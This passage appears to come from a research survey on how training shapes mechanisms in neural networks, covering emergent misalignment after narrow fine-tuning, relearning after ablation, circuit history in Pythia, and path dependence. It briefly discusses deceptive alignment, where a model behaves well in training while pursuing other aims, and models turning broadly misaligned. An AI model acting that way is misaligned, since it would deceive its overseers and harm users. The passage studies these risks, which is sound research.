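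Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better solutions without a penalty by varying the learning schedule to reach different low-loss solutions. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. Much of the outcome may therefore depend on what the model learned in its original training.

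This evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on such data usually produces general misalignment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalizes so broadly, and that scores can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers. "Narrow" and "general" describe behaviour, so two generally misaligned models might still produce their answers by different mechanisms.

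### Removing a mechanism and training again

Self-repair happens in a trained network without any change to its weights, whereas relearning after removal tests whether further training can restore a lost ability, and how. If the ability returns while the original components remain blocked, other parts of the network can learn to provide it. If the researchers leave those components unblocked, the original mechanism may form again.

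How quickly a network relearns a task also helps show whether the old mechanism was fully removed. If the network first took 50,000 steps to learn the task and relearns it in 500, it has probably kept much of that mechanism. Even a slow recovery starts from weights that developed alongside the removed mechanism, so it may favour a similar replacement. Training a new network with the mechanism blocked from the start avoids this bias.

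The return of general misalignment in Turner and colleagues' experiment is one example of relearning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment once the responses in the training data were matched for length. Before that, a small number of good examples had seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in length. The study found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism came back each time.

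### Explaining a mechanism by its history

In her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should explain a network's mechanisms through the process that produced them. For centuries, she writes, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a generous host. The evolution of brood parasites shows that the bird is being exploited. Saphra calls methods that look only at a finished model "interpretability creationism". She objects that without knowing how a system developed, it is hard to tell a useful analysis from an appealing story.

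Chen, Saphra and colleagues describe two ways a structure in a finished model can be misleading. It may be a side effect of training that does nothing useful. It may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone. A vestigial structure was useful early in training and is no longer needed, but it is so entangled with other parts that removing it still causes damage, so an ablation could make it look essential.

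Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models go through such a stage on the IOI task, ranking the wrong name higher early in training. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the other only 31.7% of the time, although its general language modelling was improving. The same dip occurred in nine more runs that varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights.

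The cause was that some heads already copied the repeated name to the output, while the head that later suppresses this name had barely developed. Replacing the activations at the name's second mention raised the average logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training, so activations at a position that had hurt the model's performance later became essential to it. Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's final weights into early checkpoints of three model sizes, which produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement in logit difference that the models otherwise made by the end of training.

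These results support Saphra's argument that an important part of a circuit's development can be missing from the finished circuit. But two networks with identical weights have the same mechanism even if their histories differ, so a description of what a network does now doesn't include its history. History matters for choosing between descriptions that fit equally well, and especially for the reachability claim. The dip also appeared in every run, so a complicated history doesn't by itself make the outcome contingent.

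Researchers debate whether training is path dependent, meaning that its history affects the outcome. This applies Beatty's causal-dependence sense of contingency to training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) contrasts two possibilities. If path dependence is high, the order in which a network learns features affects the final model. A feature that forms early can remove the need for another that would have done the same job, so interventions early in training can be powerful. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same result by many routes. Researchers could then predict the result from general biases of the training procedure without following the details of training, but early interventions would be less likely to change it.

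Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers both possibilities plausible because researchers understand these preferences so poorly. For each case, he assesses the risk that a model will behave well in training while pursuing other aims. According to *speculation on path dependance in large language models*, some aspects of a model probably depend heavily on its training path and others do not.

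The experiments so far fit the mixed view. In Musat and colleagues' networks, the initial weights determined which layers formed the circuit but not which algorithm it followed. BERT's attention structure recovered from early suppression but not from prolonged suppression, so the order of learning mattered there. The narrowly misaligned models, by contrast, moved to the general solution even though they started from another one. *Same features, different encodings* compares networks that learned three simple tasks either steadily or after a long delay. The route affected how the networks encoded features more than which features they had.

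### What else the intervention changes

The main objection to all these experiments is that they change more than their target. Turner and colleagues' penalty, for instance, also teaches the model to preserve its behaviour on other topics, which training on bad medical advice alone would not do. An alternative mechanism found this way may differ from the one an unmodified run would have reached if the usual mechanism had failed to form.

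The objection matters less for the expressibility claim. If a penalty only affects training, the finished network runs without it, and its weights show that the architecture can implement the mechanism. Singh and colleagues' one-head networks also show this, because setting the other heads' output weights to zero gives an ordinary network that does the same thing. A network that still needs activations supplied by the researchers doesn't show that the architecture can implement the mechanism by itself.

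For the reachability claim, researchers need to separate the effect of losing the mechanism from the other effects of the intervention. One control is a sham intervention, in which a team trains some BERT models with a penalty on grammatical links and others with an equally strong penalty on random links between words at similar distances. If both groups got worse by the same amount, the loss of grammatical structure would not explain the damage. Researchers could also block the same mechanism in different ways, for example with a penalty in some runs and clamping in others. The two methods have different side effects, so an alternative mechanism that appears with both is less likely to be a product of either.

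Researchers can then look for the alternative mechanism in ordinary training runs with new seeds. Finding it even once would show that training can produce it without the intervention. If they don't find it, the number of runs sets an upper bound on how common it can be, even if the intervention produced it easily.
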